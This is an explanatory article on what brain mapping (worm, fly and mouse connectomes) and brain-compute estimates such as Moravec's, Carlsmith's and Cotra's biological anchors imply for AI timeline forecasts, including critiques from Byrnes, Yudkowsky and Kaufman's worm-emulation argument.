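# What brain mapping tells forecasters about AI timelines

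## Connectomes, emulation and how forecasters use the brain

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Forecasters have used the human brain in these forecasts for decades because it is the only working example of general intelligence available to study. Brain mapping, a separate line of work in neuroscience, produces connectomes, which are maps of every neuron in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, dates the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal to 1986, when a group in Cambridge published the wiring of a worm one millimetre long. Whole-brain maps of the adult fruit fly have appeared since 2024, and a map of a small block of mouse cortex came out in 2025. Forecasts based on the brain make assumptions about how much brains compute,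 how hard they are to copy and how much of their function depends on their wiring. Researchers can now check some of these assumptions in small animals.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in passing signals. It receives input through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal through another branching fibre, the axon. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes the nervous system as a relay of such cells that runs from the sense organs to the neurons that make muscles contract. Many neurons signal in spikes. When enough input arrives at once, the voltage across the cell's membrane crosses a threshold and a pulse lasting about a millisecond travels down the axon. Others, including most of the worm's, use graded changes of voltage. The signal crosses to the next cell at a synapse, usually through a chemical called a neurotransmitter,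 which pushes the receiving neuron closer to firing (excitation) or further from it (inhibition). Some neurons also have electrical synapses, or gap junctions, where current flows directly from cell to cell. A single neuron can connect to thousands of others.

### Making a connectome

Mapping destroys the tissue, so any recording from the living brain has to come first. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the usual sequence. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, take the brain out and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They image every slice with an electron microscope, because ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve the finest fibres or the narrow gap at a synapse. Software aligns the images into a three-dimensional block and traces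 each cell through it. People then correct the tracing, a step called proofreading.

For the worm, people did nearly all of this by hand. White, Southgate and colleagues (1986), in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, worked mostly from about 8,000 photographic prints. They labelled each fibre with drafting pens and carried the labels from print to print until every fibre led back to a cell body. They recorded each synapse twice, once from each side, and rechecked any they had recorded only once. Their most common mistake was to swap two labels while following a long, featureless bundle. The map combines data from several animals and describes the hermaphrodite, except that some of its motor neurons come from a male. Jain and Lichtman estimate that the work took a decade. By 2021, researchers had mapped eight more worms in two years.

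The mouse map gives a better idea of the work today. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, first recorded about 75,900 neurons in one mouse while it watched film clips. They used calcium imaging, which records many neurons at once through a fluorescent signal that tracks their activity slowly and indirectly. They then cut roughly a cubic millimetre of the same cortex into 27,972 slices. Staff watched the cutting machine around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it before it lost several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes then took about six months to image the slices. The automatic tracing got most dendrites right. Axons are thinner and their traces break more often, and a long one can need hundreds of corrections. After more than a million edits, some by software, only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons,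 and some of these axons have been traced further than others.

Tracing software keeps improving. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe the type of neural network behind the map of the male fly, which starts from a single pixel and spreads to every other pixel of the same object. Yet the fly maps still took decades of labour each:

- Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, estimate 33 person-years of proofreading for FlyWire, the map of a female fly's brain.
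- Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, report 38.6 person-years, spread over 155 proofreaders, for a female's brain together with the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord.
- Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, estimate 44 person-years for the brain and nerve cord of a male.

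This labour accounts for a large part of a map's cost, which explains much of the interest in a different technique, expansion microscopy. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells, moving its parts far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish them. Light microscopy also lets them attach coloured labels to particular proteins, which electron microscopy mostly cannot show, and give each neuron a molecular barcode that software can use to match its fragments. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, expansion methods have reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres, enough for dense tracing in mouse cortex. Other groups have imaged entire mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, but at lower resolution. Nobody has yet combined that resolution and speed at the scale of a mammalian brain, and nearly all existing synapse-level maps come from electron microscopy.

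### What the map records and what it omits

A connectome is mainly a long list of connected pairs of neurons, with the number of contacts one makes onto the other. It also records the shape and position of each cell, which researchers use to sort neurons into types. The recent fly maps add a predicted neurotransmitter. A neural network predicts it from the electron microscope images, and Dorkenwald and colleagues then assign one transmitter to each neuron, although some fly neurons release more than one. Modelers use the prediction to decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it contacts. They generally treat neurons that release acetylcholine as excitatory and those that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory.

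Even the synapse counts are incomplete. In FlyWire, the software detected about 130 million synapses, but only 54.5 million of them, or about 42%, join two proofread neurons. Most of the others end on small twigs that nobody has attached to a cell. The share joining two proofread neurons is 40% in the male map and 18% in the female brain-and-cord map. The loss mainly affects weak connections. Dorkenwald and colleagues find nearly all connections with more than nine synapses, and for most analyses they ignore those with fewer than five to screen out false detections.

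Brains also differ from one animal to another. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, a companion study to FlyWire, compared the FlyWire map with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Connections that had more than ten synapses or supplied more than 1% of the receiving cell's input nearly always appeared in both. The number of synapses in a given connection varied a good deal, even between the two halves of one brain. One fly's map therefore predicts other flies' strong connections fairly well, but their exact weights poorly.

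A connectome lacks several things that a working model needs. It does not show how excitable each neuron is, which depends on the ion channels in its membrane, or how strong each contact is. Modellers usually assume that strength rises in proportion to the number of contacts, but Dorkenwald and colleagues point out that an inhibitory synapse in the fly can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. Jain and Lichtman note that neuromodulation, chemical signalling that often acts outside synapses and changes how neurons respond, can reconfigure a circuit without any change that standard microscopy would detect. The map is a snapshot of one dead animal, so it does not show plasticity, the change in the strength or existence of synapses that underlies learning. The fly maps also lack electrical synapses, which their images are too coarse to identify; the worm map includes about 600.

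The people who make the maps already know about these gaps. White and colleagues wrote in 1986 that their diagram was unlikely to match the functional connections exactly, since some transmitters act at a distance, without a contact visible under a microscope. It is still unclear whether modellers can do without the missing quantities or infer them from the ones they have, and much of the disagreement about brains and AI timelines is about this question.

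### What researchers have mapped

In 1979 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, used "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request. Bae and colleagues quote him at the start of their paper, and their results come close to meeting that request. The table compares their map with the others. For scale, it also includes two brains that nobody has mapped, with figures from Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of the survey, and from Jain and Lichtman.

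| Nervous system | Published | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 1986 | 302 | about 5,000 chemical, plus 2,000 onto muscle | White and colleagues |
| Female fly brain (FlyWire) | October 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Mouse visual cortex, about 1 mm³ | April 2025 | about 120,000 | 524 million detected | Bae and colleagues; Zanichelli and colleagues |
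| Female fly brain and nerve cord | June 2026 | about 156,000 | order of 100 million | Bates and colleagues |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | about 166,700 | 125 million | Berg and colleagues; Januszewski and Jain |
| *Whole mouse brain* | no map | about 70 million | about 200 billion, from density | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| *Whole human brain* | no map | about 86 billion | trillions | Zanichelli and colleagues; Jain and Lichtman |

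The synapse counts in the table are not directly comparable. Software detected 312 million contacts in the male fly and 130 million in FlyWire's female, but the male does not have twice the wiring. Its map includes the nerve cord, and much of the gap probably comes from differences in imaging and detection. The mouse figure counts every contact the software found, whether or not anyone has traced the cells on either side. Dorkenwald and colleagues reserve the word "connectome" for an entire nervous system, or at least an entire brain, so the mouse block qualifies only in a looser sense.

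The male fly map is the largest so far by number of neurons. A mouse brain has about 420 times as many, and a human brain about half a million times as many. No vertebrate brain has a fully proofread map yet, though a map of the larval zebrafish brain, which has about 100,000 neurons, is in progress. The largest human sample at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

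### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between "simulation" and "emulation", which people often use interchangeably. Their distinction follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs by any internal means. An emulation reproduces the outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at a stated level of biological detail. The level must be stated because the same model could count as an emulation at the level of whole neurons but not at the level of molecules.

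Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, and many different mechanisms could have generated the same pages. Likewise, a model fitted to recordings of neurons can match the data well without working the way the brain does.

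Zanichelli and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for emulation. A model has to cover approximately all of the brain's neurons, take its connections from an accurate connectome, distinguish types of cell, represent each neuron at least as a point (a single unit without internal shape) and run at the timescale of spikes. A model that meets the standard may still be inaccurate, since accuracy is measured separately. The list in their summary includes neither plasticity nor neuromodulation, so a model could meet the standard and be unable to learn. Forecasters have another reason to distinguish the two words, because an AI system can do a person's work by matching outputs alone.

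### Counting computation

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second, and the two are often confused. Training an AI model takes a total amount of computation, measured in FLOP, while running a brain model in real time takes a rate of computation, measured in FLOP/s. Multiplying the rate by the time gives the total, so a machine that sustains 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros) for a day performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a model of one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s, covering both point neurons and neurons with five compartments.

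### Three uses of the brain in forecasting

Some forecasters estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to match what a human brain can do, then ask when AI developers will be able to afford that much computing. Others see the brain as something to copy, in whole or in part, so the date of advanced AI could depend on how quickly neuroscientists learn to map and model brains. A third group treats the brain as evidence of how hard intelligence is. They reason that if scientists cannot explain a worm with 302 neurons, even with its wiring diagram, machines that match people may be further away than the growth of computing suggests.

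## The case for dating AI by the brain's computing power

Forecasters who date AI by computing power start from the fact that the brain is a finite physical object that can do science, write programs and run companies with limited processing power. They infer that some finite number of FLOP/s must be enough for a computer to do the same work, given the right software. A brain-compute estimate gives a figure for that number, and forecasters turn the figure into a date by extending the trend in the price of computing.

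### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started with the retina in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million fibres leave the retina, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total for the whole brain to 10<sup>14</sup>. An instruction is close enough to a FLOP for an estimate this rough.

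The calculation assumes that the programs did what the retina does, and that the rest of the brain does about as much processing for its size. Moravec offered chess as a check. By his measure, the specialised machines that reached world-champion level had about a thirtieth of a human brain's processing power. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about one thirtieth. That would make Kasparov and the machines about equal, but the check is weak because nobody had measured his efficiency independently.

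Moravec (1997) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He also argued that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers' computers do, a claim he needed to get from a date for hardware to a date for AI. His dates for AI itself varied more. *Hans Moravec*, a wiki entry on him, quotes an account of a 1988 forecast of human-level AI by 2010. *Rise of the Robots* kept his figure of 100 trillion instructions per second but predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Grace (2015) records that by 2009 he thought the gap would take another 20 or 30 years to close, apparently because computing costs had been falling more slowly since 1990. The same estimate of the brain's computing power can therefore lead to AI dates decades apart, depending on how fast hardware gets cheaper and how long the software takes to follow.

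### How much computing is enough

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the most thorough estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. A computer matches the brain, in his sense, if it can perform the same cognitive tasks, where a task is a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. A computer could do all this without copying any of the brain's biology, so the question is about simulation rather than emulation. Carlsmith does not assume that the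 brain performs anything like FLOPs.

He considers four methods:

- The mechanistic method counts the operations it would take to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith relies on this one most.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already approximate, and scales up. Moravec's estimate belongs here. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, partly because it is unclear how many FLOP/s a full replacement for the retina would need, and partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.
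- The limit method starts from the brain's energy use. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain's energy budget puts a ceiling on its computation. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the requirement exceeds this ceiling, though he does not find the argument airtight.
- The communication method uses the amount of information that moves around inside the brain as evidence of its capacity. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not vet the estimates.

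The main mechanistic estimate is based on the number of synapses, the number of spikes that reach each one per second and the number of FLOP it takes to model one such event. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which builds on Carlsmith's work, cites his figures of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and roughly 0.1 to 2 spikes per second at each.

The cost of an event depends on how much detail matters. Modellers often summarise a spike's effect on the receiving neuron as a single number, the synaptic weight. In the simplest model, one operation adds that weight to the neuron's running total. A model in which the effect changes over time needs more. Between 1 and 100 FLOP per event gives approximately Carlsmith's range:

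| | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | FLOP per spike | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.1 | 1 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Middle | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.3 | 10 | about 10<sup>15</sup> |
| High | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 | 100 | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

Carlsmith finds it plausible that between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s is enough. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> would do, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%. The count leaves out neuromodulation, electrical synapses and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), some of which may also process information. Carlsmith sees reasons to go both higher and lower, but finds the reasons to go lower stronger. A model with much more biological detail would need far more computing power, but only the detail that affects performance matters here.

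The estimates depend heavily on where one puts the burden of proof. Some of the experts Carlsmith spoke to start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more complexity is necessary, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that it can be left out. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, warns that his experts were not a representative sample and probably leaned towards lower figures. He also assumes that memory and communication between chips are never the limit, although in practice they often are. His figures are best read as amounts of computing power that are probably enough to do what the brain does. The minimum could be much lower, since the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's.

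Computers of this power already existed in 2020. According to Carlsmith, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could perform 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so in theory ten of them would match his central estimate for about $100,000. No AI system of the time came close to matching a person across the full range of tasks. The missing part was software, which in modern AI comes from training, and training takes far more computation than running the finished model. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that used about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to label a picture and about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much. A forecast that counts only the computation needed to run a brain-sized model therefore omits most of the computation required.

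### From running a brain to training one

Cotra, who was Carlsmith's colleague, tried to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she explains that she uses as a proxy a single trained model general enough to bring about that change if companies ran many copies of it everywhere. She estimates how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer will be able to pay for it.

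Nobody had trained anything comparable, so Cotra used biological anchors, quantities from biology that suggest how much computation the training might need. She built a probability distribution around each of six anchors and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about 32 years, or 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, to grow from an infant to a highly productive adult. If the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the total is:

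10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> s = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

That is only about ten times the computation DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft. Cotra thought the real requirement would be higher, even for someone who accepts this anchor, because AI models were learning much less efficiently than people. She estimated that the language model GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as what a face looks like. She multiplied the anchor by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, to get 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

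Cotra then made an adjustment based on the market. Training AlphaStar cost only about a million dollars, so if a run of that scale could produce transformative AI, some company would presumably have done it already. She ruled out anything below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and reduced the probability of anything between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup>, which raised the median for the lifetime anchor to about 10<sup>28</sup>.

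For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that AI developers have to repeat the whole search by which natural selection produced the human brain. Neurons first appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. She takes the average ancestor to be a worm like *C. elegans*, which performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, and assumes that 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at any time. Together they perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP every second, and 10<sup>41</sup> over the whole period. She leaves this figure unadjusted, although she sees ways to improve on evolution, such as keeping populations small to save computation.

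The genome anchor assumes that the model needs about as much computing power to run as a brain, but that training has to find only about as much information as the human genome holds. That is about 750 million bytes, far less than the synapses of the brain it helps to build hold. Evolution therefore searched among compact recipes for brains, and AI researchers might be able to do the same. Cotra doubted that they could do so soon, because they would have to design a network with over a million times fewer adjustable numbers than is usual for the computing power it takes to run. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. Cotra calculated that, if the anchor were right, training a model the size of a mouse's brain that picks up new video games quickly should have cost about $2.25 million, but nobody had managed it.

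### The neural-network anchors

Cotra gives most of the weight to three anchors that combine the brain's size with the way neural networks learn. She assumes that a transformative model would use about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second, the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for AI designs being less efficient.

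Next, Cotra estimates the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A typical network uses 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. To keep up with human speech, reading and reactions, the network would have to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Cotra settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

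Larger networks need more training data. Cotra measures the data in effective horizons. One effective horizon is roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word of a text, the horizon is very short. For running a long project, it could be months, because the results of a decision take that long to appear. The training cost is then:

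Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K P*<sup>α</sup>

Here *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *H* is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and *K P*<sup>α</sup> is the number of horizons needed to train a model with *P* parameters. Cotra estimated *K* and α from theory and experiments with existing networks. She put α at about 0.8, so the data needed grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. With a horizon of 32 seconds, her median is 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. Dividing this by *F* and *H* gives about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> horizons, or one for every ten parameters.

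The horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, a range of about a hundred million to one, and the computing power needed for training rises in direct proportion to the horizon. In one of her examples, 20% of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, 20% of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, which gives an average horizon of 4.4 years. If the share is 80% at each step, the average is 15 minutes. Several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next would take most of the computing power, which favours short horizons. She first favoured long ones, since learning a complicated skill over months seemed essential, but ended up unsure.

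The table gives her medians and weights for all six anchors:

| Anchor | What sets the cost of training | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's learning from birth to age 32, with adjustments | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon of about 32 seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized running cost, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
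| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon of about a year | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case Cotra assumed no transformative AI this century. She called the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" and thought there was an 80% chance that that much computing or less would be enough. The weights were her own judgement, and she expected other people to choose differently. She was more confident that evolution's total would be enough. Natural selection had worked on object recognition and movement for hundreds of millions of years, yet AI systems could already do both after training runs that used less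 computing than evolution did in a second.

### From FLOP to dates

Three trends determine when developers can afford a given amount of training. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by a research group that tracks computing in AI, lists Cotra's assumptions from 2025 onwards:

- The price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, and levels off after falling by a factor of a million.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.
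- Better algorithms halve the computation a given result requires every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

The first two trends determine how much raw computation a developer can buy. Multiplying that by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute, which the forecast compares with the requirements in the table. While all three trends hold, effective compute grows about tenfold every two and a half years. Cotra notes that a model ten times as large needs roughly 100 times the training, because it also needs more data. A tenfold error in the brain-compute estimate would therefore move the date given by a neural-network anchor by about five years, or about eight once spending has stopped growing. Much of the method's appeal is that exponential growth turns even Carlsmith's range, which spans a factor of 10,000, into a difference of decades.

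Epoch AI reports the combined forecast as about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability passes 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, gives similar figures in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. He estimates that training a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars when he wrote. That is far more than all the wealth in the world, which helps explain why nobody had tried.

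Karnofsky also compared the framework with the AI of the day. By its measure of size, the largest models before 2020 were comparable to a honeybee's brain, and GPT-3 was a little smaller than a mouse's. An intern at Open Philanthropy looked for the most impressive things honeybees can do and concluded that AI systems appeared able to do them. Karnofsky thought GPT-3 sounded like a person who gives each word no more than a second's thought, which is about what one would expect from a model approaching brain size that had trained on short horizons. This comparison resembles Moravec's use of chess. It shows the framework fits what people could already observe, but comparing a language model with a bee leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

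### Is machine learning efficient enough?

The forecast relies on three premises. The first is that the brain shows that some amount of computing is enough for human-level intelligence, and Carlsmith's report is the main support for this. The second is that machine learning is not vastly less efficient than the biological process it stands in for. The third is that computing is the bottleneck, so the other ingredients will be available at about the time developers can pay for the training.

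Cotra draws on a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano of the efficiency of human technologies and their natural counterparts. Human-made devices typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra treats running a model as similar to running a device, and training it as similar to manufacturing one. This is partly why she multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by ten and a lifetime's FLOP by 1,000. The comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to think that growth in computing can close the gap between brains and machines.

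Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues that the lifetime anchor deserves much more than 5% weight if three assumptions hold: human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, people could understand that algorithm, and researchers will eventually find it. Byrnes does not fully endorse these assumptions.

If these claims are true, Cotra's main objections to the lifetime anchor lose their force. She doubted it because existing networks need far more data than a child does, but a different algorithm might need less. She also argued that if so little computing power were enough, companies would already have trained such a system. Byrnes replies that they could not have done so with an algorithm nobody had discovered.

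Byrnes also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. By his rough figures, running Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on existing chips would take about 200 kilowatts, whereas a brain uses about 20 watts. The translation from neurons into FLOP has already made the computer 10,000 times less efficient than the brain, so he sees no reason to add another factor of 1,000. He would use a factor below one, because modeling neurons can take much more computation than doing their job directly. For example, a circuit of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity round and round could be replaced by one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

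On these assumptions, Byrnes considers it plausible (a probability above 25%) that training would cost less than $10 million and that industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years of the algorithm's discovery. Neural networks took about seven years to go from their 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to the billion-parameter language model GPT-2, and much of the equipment and expertise built up since then would carry over. He does not say when anyone will find the algorithm, so the uncertainty shifts from the amount of computing to the progress of neuroscience and AI theory. Someone who doubts that a simple algorithm exists can accept the rest of the argument without changing their forecast.

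### Bounds on the date

Some historical evidence supports the premise that computing is the bottleneck. Epoch AI points out that researchers proposed many of deep learning's successful methods decades before they had enough computing to make them competitive. It also cites a ten-billion-fold growth in computing since 2010, compared with a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of algorithms since 2012. But training a model also takes researchers, experiments, data and a way for the model to practise the task many times. Karnofsky accepts that setting up this practice could prove prohibitively difficult for the most important tasks.

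*Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute, reports that the forecast's best-known critic, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, rejects the method and expects AI earlier. Karnofsky argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism is about assumptions the forecast explicitly does not make.

His fuller defence is that critics misread what the method is for. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concedes that developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI in the way Cotra models, with one enormous run of trial and error. He expects narrower systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually take on more of the work. Nor does the forecast resemble a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature. It leaves out factors that are almost certain to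 matter, such as new kinds of algorithm and shortages of training data. He therefore does not treat 2050 as the most likely year. He uses the calculation to decide which probabilities he could take seriously:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

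If Cotra's trends hold, by 2060 developers could afford to build models ten times the size of a human brain and train them on tasks where a single attempt takes an enormous amount of computation. They would also have had 40 years to find better algorithms and collect data. Karnofsky would be at least mildly surprised if this were not enough. On most subjects he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof. By 2100, on the same trends, developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed.

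His upper limit for 2036 comes from the long horizons. If the important tasks need them, he finds it hard to imagine enough computing by then, and even with enough computing, 15 years might be too short to assemble the data. The lower limit reflects the possibility that short horizons are enough, or that early profits from AI pay for faster progress in chips and algorithms. Karnofsky suspects that the whole forecast is too late, because it estimates the cost of a brute-force method, and researchers could find a cheaper one. That error would matter less for a latest date than for a point estimate, because if brute force would be affordable by 2060, a cheaper method would only bring the date forward.

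## The objections from unsolved small brains and from different designs

Karnofsky's bounds depend on the assumption that developers who can afford enough computing will find a way to turn it into intelligence. Some critics doubt this because scientists still cannot simulate a worm's nervous system, even though doing so would take hardly any computing power. They conclude that AI is further off than the computing trend suggests. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues instead that AI will use computing so differently from a brain that estimates of the brain's computing power cannot be used to predict when AI will arrive. He also suspects that Cotra's date is too late.

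### The argument from the worm

Kaufman (2011), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, reviewed the attempts to simulate *C. elegans* for LessWrong, a forum where AI and forecasting are common topics. He had been optimistic about finding a successful project. What he found were university groups that had tried for a while and moved on, after filling the gaps in their models with guesswork. He concluded that emulating a human brain was "probably hundreds of years" away. Extended to AI, the argument runs as follows:

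1. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986.
2. Computers have been able to simulate 302 neurons for at least as long.
3. Nobody has a working emulation of the worm.
4. Something other than computing power is therefore missing, most likely knowledge of how the neurons behave.
5. A human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons, so the missing knowledge will be far harder to get.
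6. AI developers need the same knowledge to build a machine that matches a person.
7. AI will therefore arrive later than forecasts based on computing power suggest.

Kaufman went only as far as the fifth step, since his subject was emulation.

The second step is well supported. A commenter on *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, a 2021 LessWrong post, estimated that simulating the worm takes about 3 billion operations per second. At that rate, one small computer card of the time could have simulated more than 60,000 worms at once.

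The third step has remained true for longer than some researchers expected. David Dalrymple, then at MIT, planned to stimulate the neurons of living worms with light thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded. In 2011 he gave a 76% chance of a complete functional simulation by June 2014 and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020, according to *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*. He left the project in 2012. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) still calls the simulation an open problem, and attributes the slow progress of OpenWorm, the best-known project, to a lack of data.

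A follow-up by Kaufman, *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014), explained that nobody could read the strengths of a living worm's connections or the thresholds at which its neurons respond, and that nobody knew how learning changes them. One robot worm of the time appeared to set every connection to either +1 or −1. As a stricter test, Kaufman proposed training two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, scanning both, and checking whether the simulated worms differ as the living ones did. Dalrymple compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left.

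All this supports the fourth step, but it gives little idea of how long the missing knowledge will take to acquire. Dalrymple later said that he would not have had to cancel when he did if he had started with $1 million. The commenter who estimated the computing cost compared modelling the worm to landing a rocket on its tail. An airliner first landed automatically in 1964, but SpaceX did not land a rocket booster until 2015. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised a booster landing by 1980 and failed, few people would have concluded that the feat was centuries away. The worm may also be a poor stand-in for larger brains, because so much of its behaviour depends on its body that a perfect model of its neurons might do nothing recognisable on its own.

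Some neuroscientists now hold a more hopeful version of the same view. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues for mapping a brain's molecules as well as its wiring, recording its activity, and then building models from the combined data. It proposes the worm for "a first actual attempt", followed by the larval zebrafish, the mouse and perhaps the human. If nobody has yet made a full attempt, Kaufman's "hundreds of years" is based on the failure of a few small projects.

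### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a broader case in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 essay in *MIT Technology Review*. They were responding to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects machines to surpass all human abilities by 2045. Kurzweil based his dates partly on the kind of calculation Moravec had made. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023.

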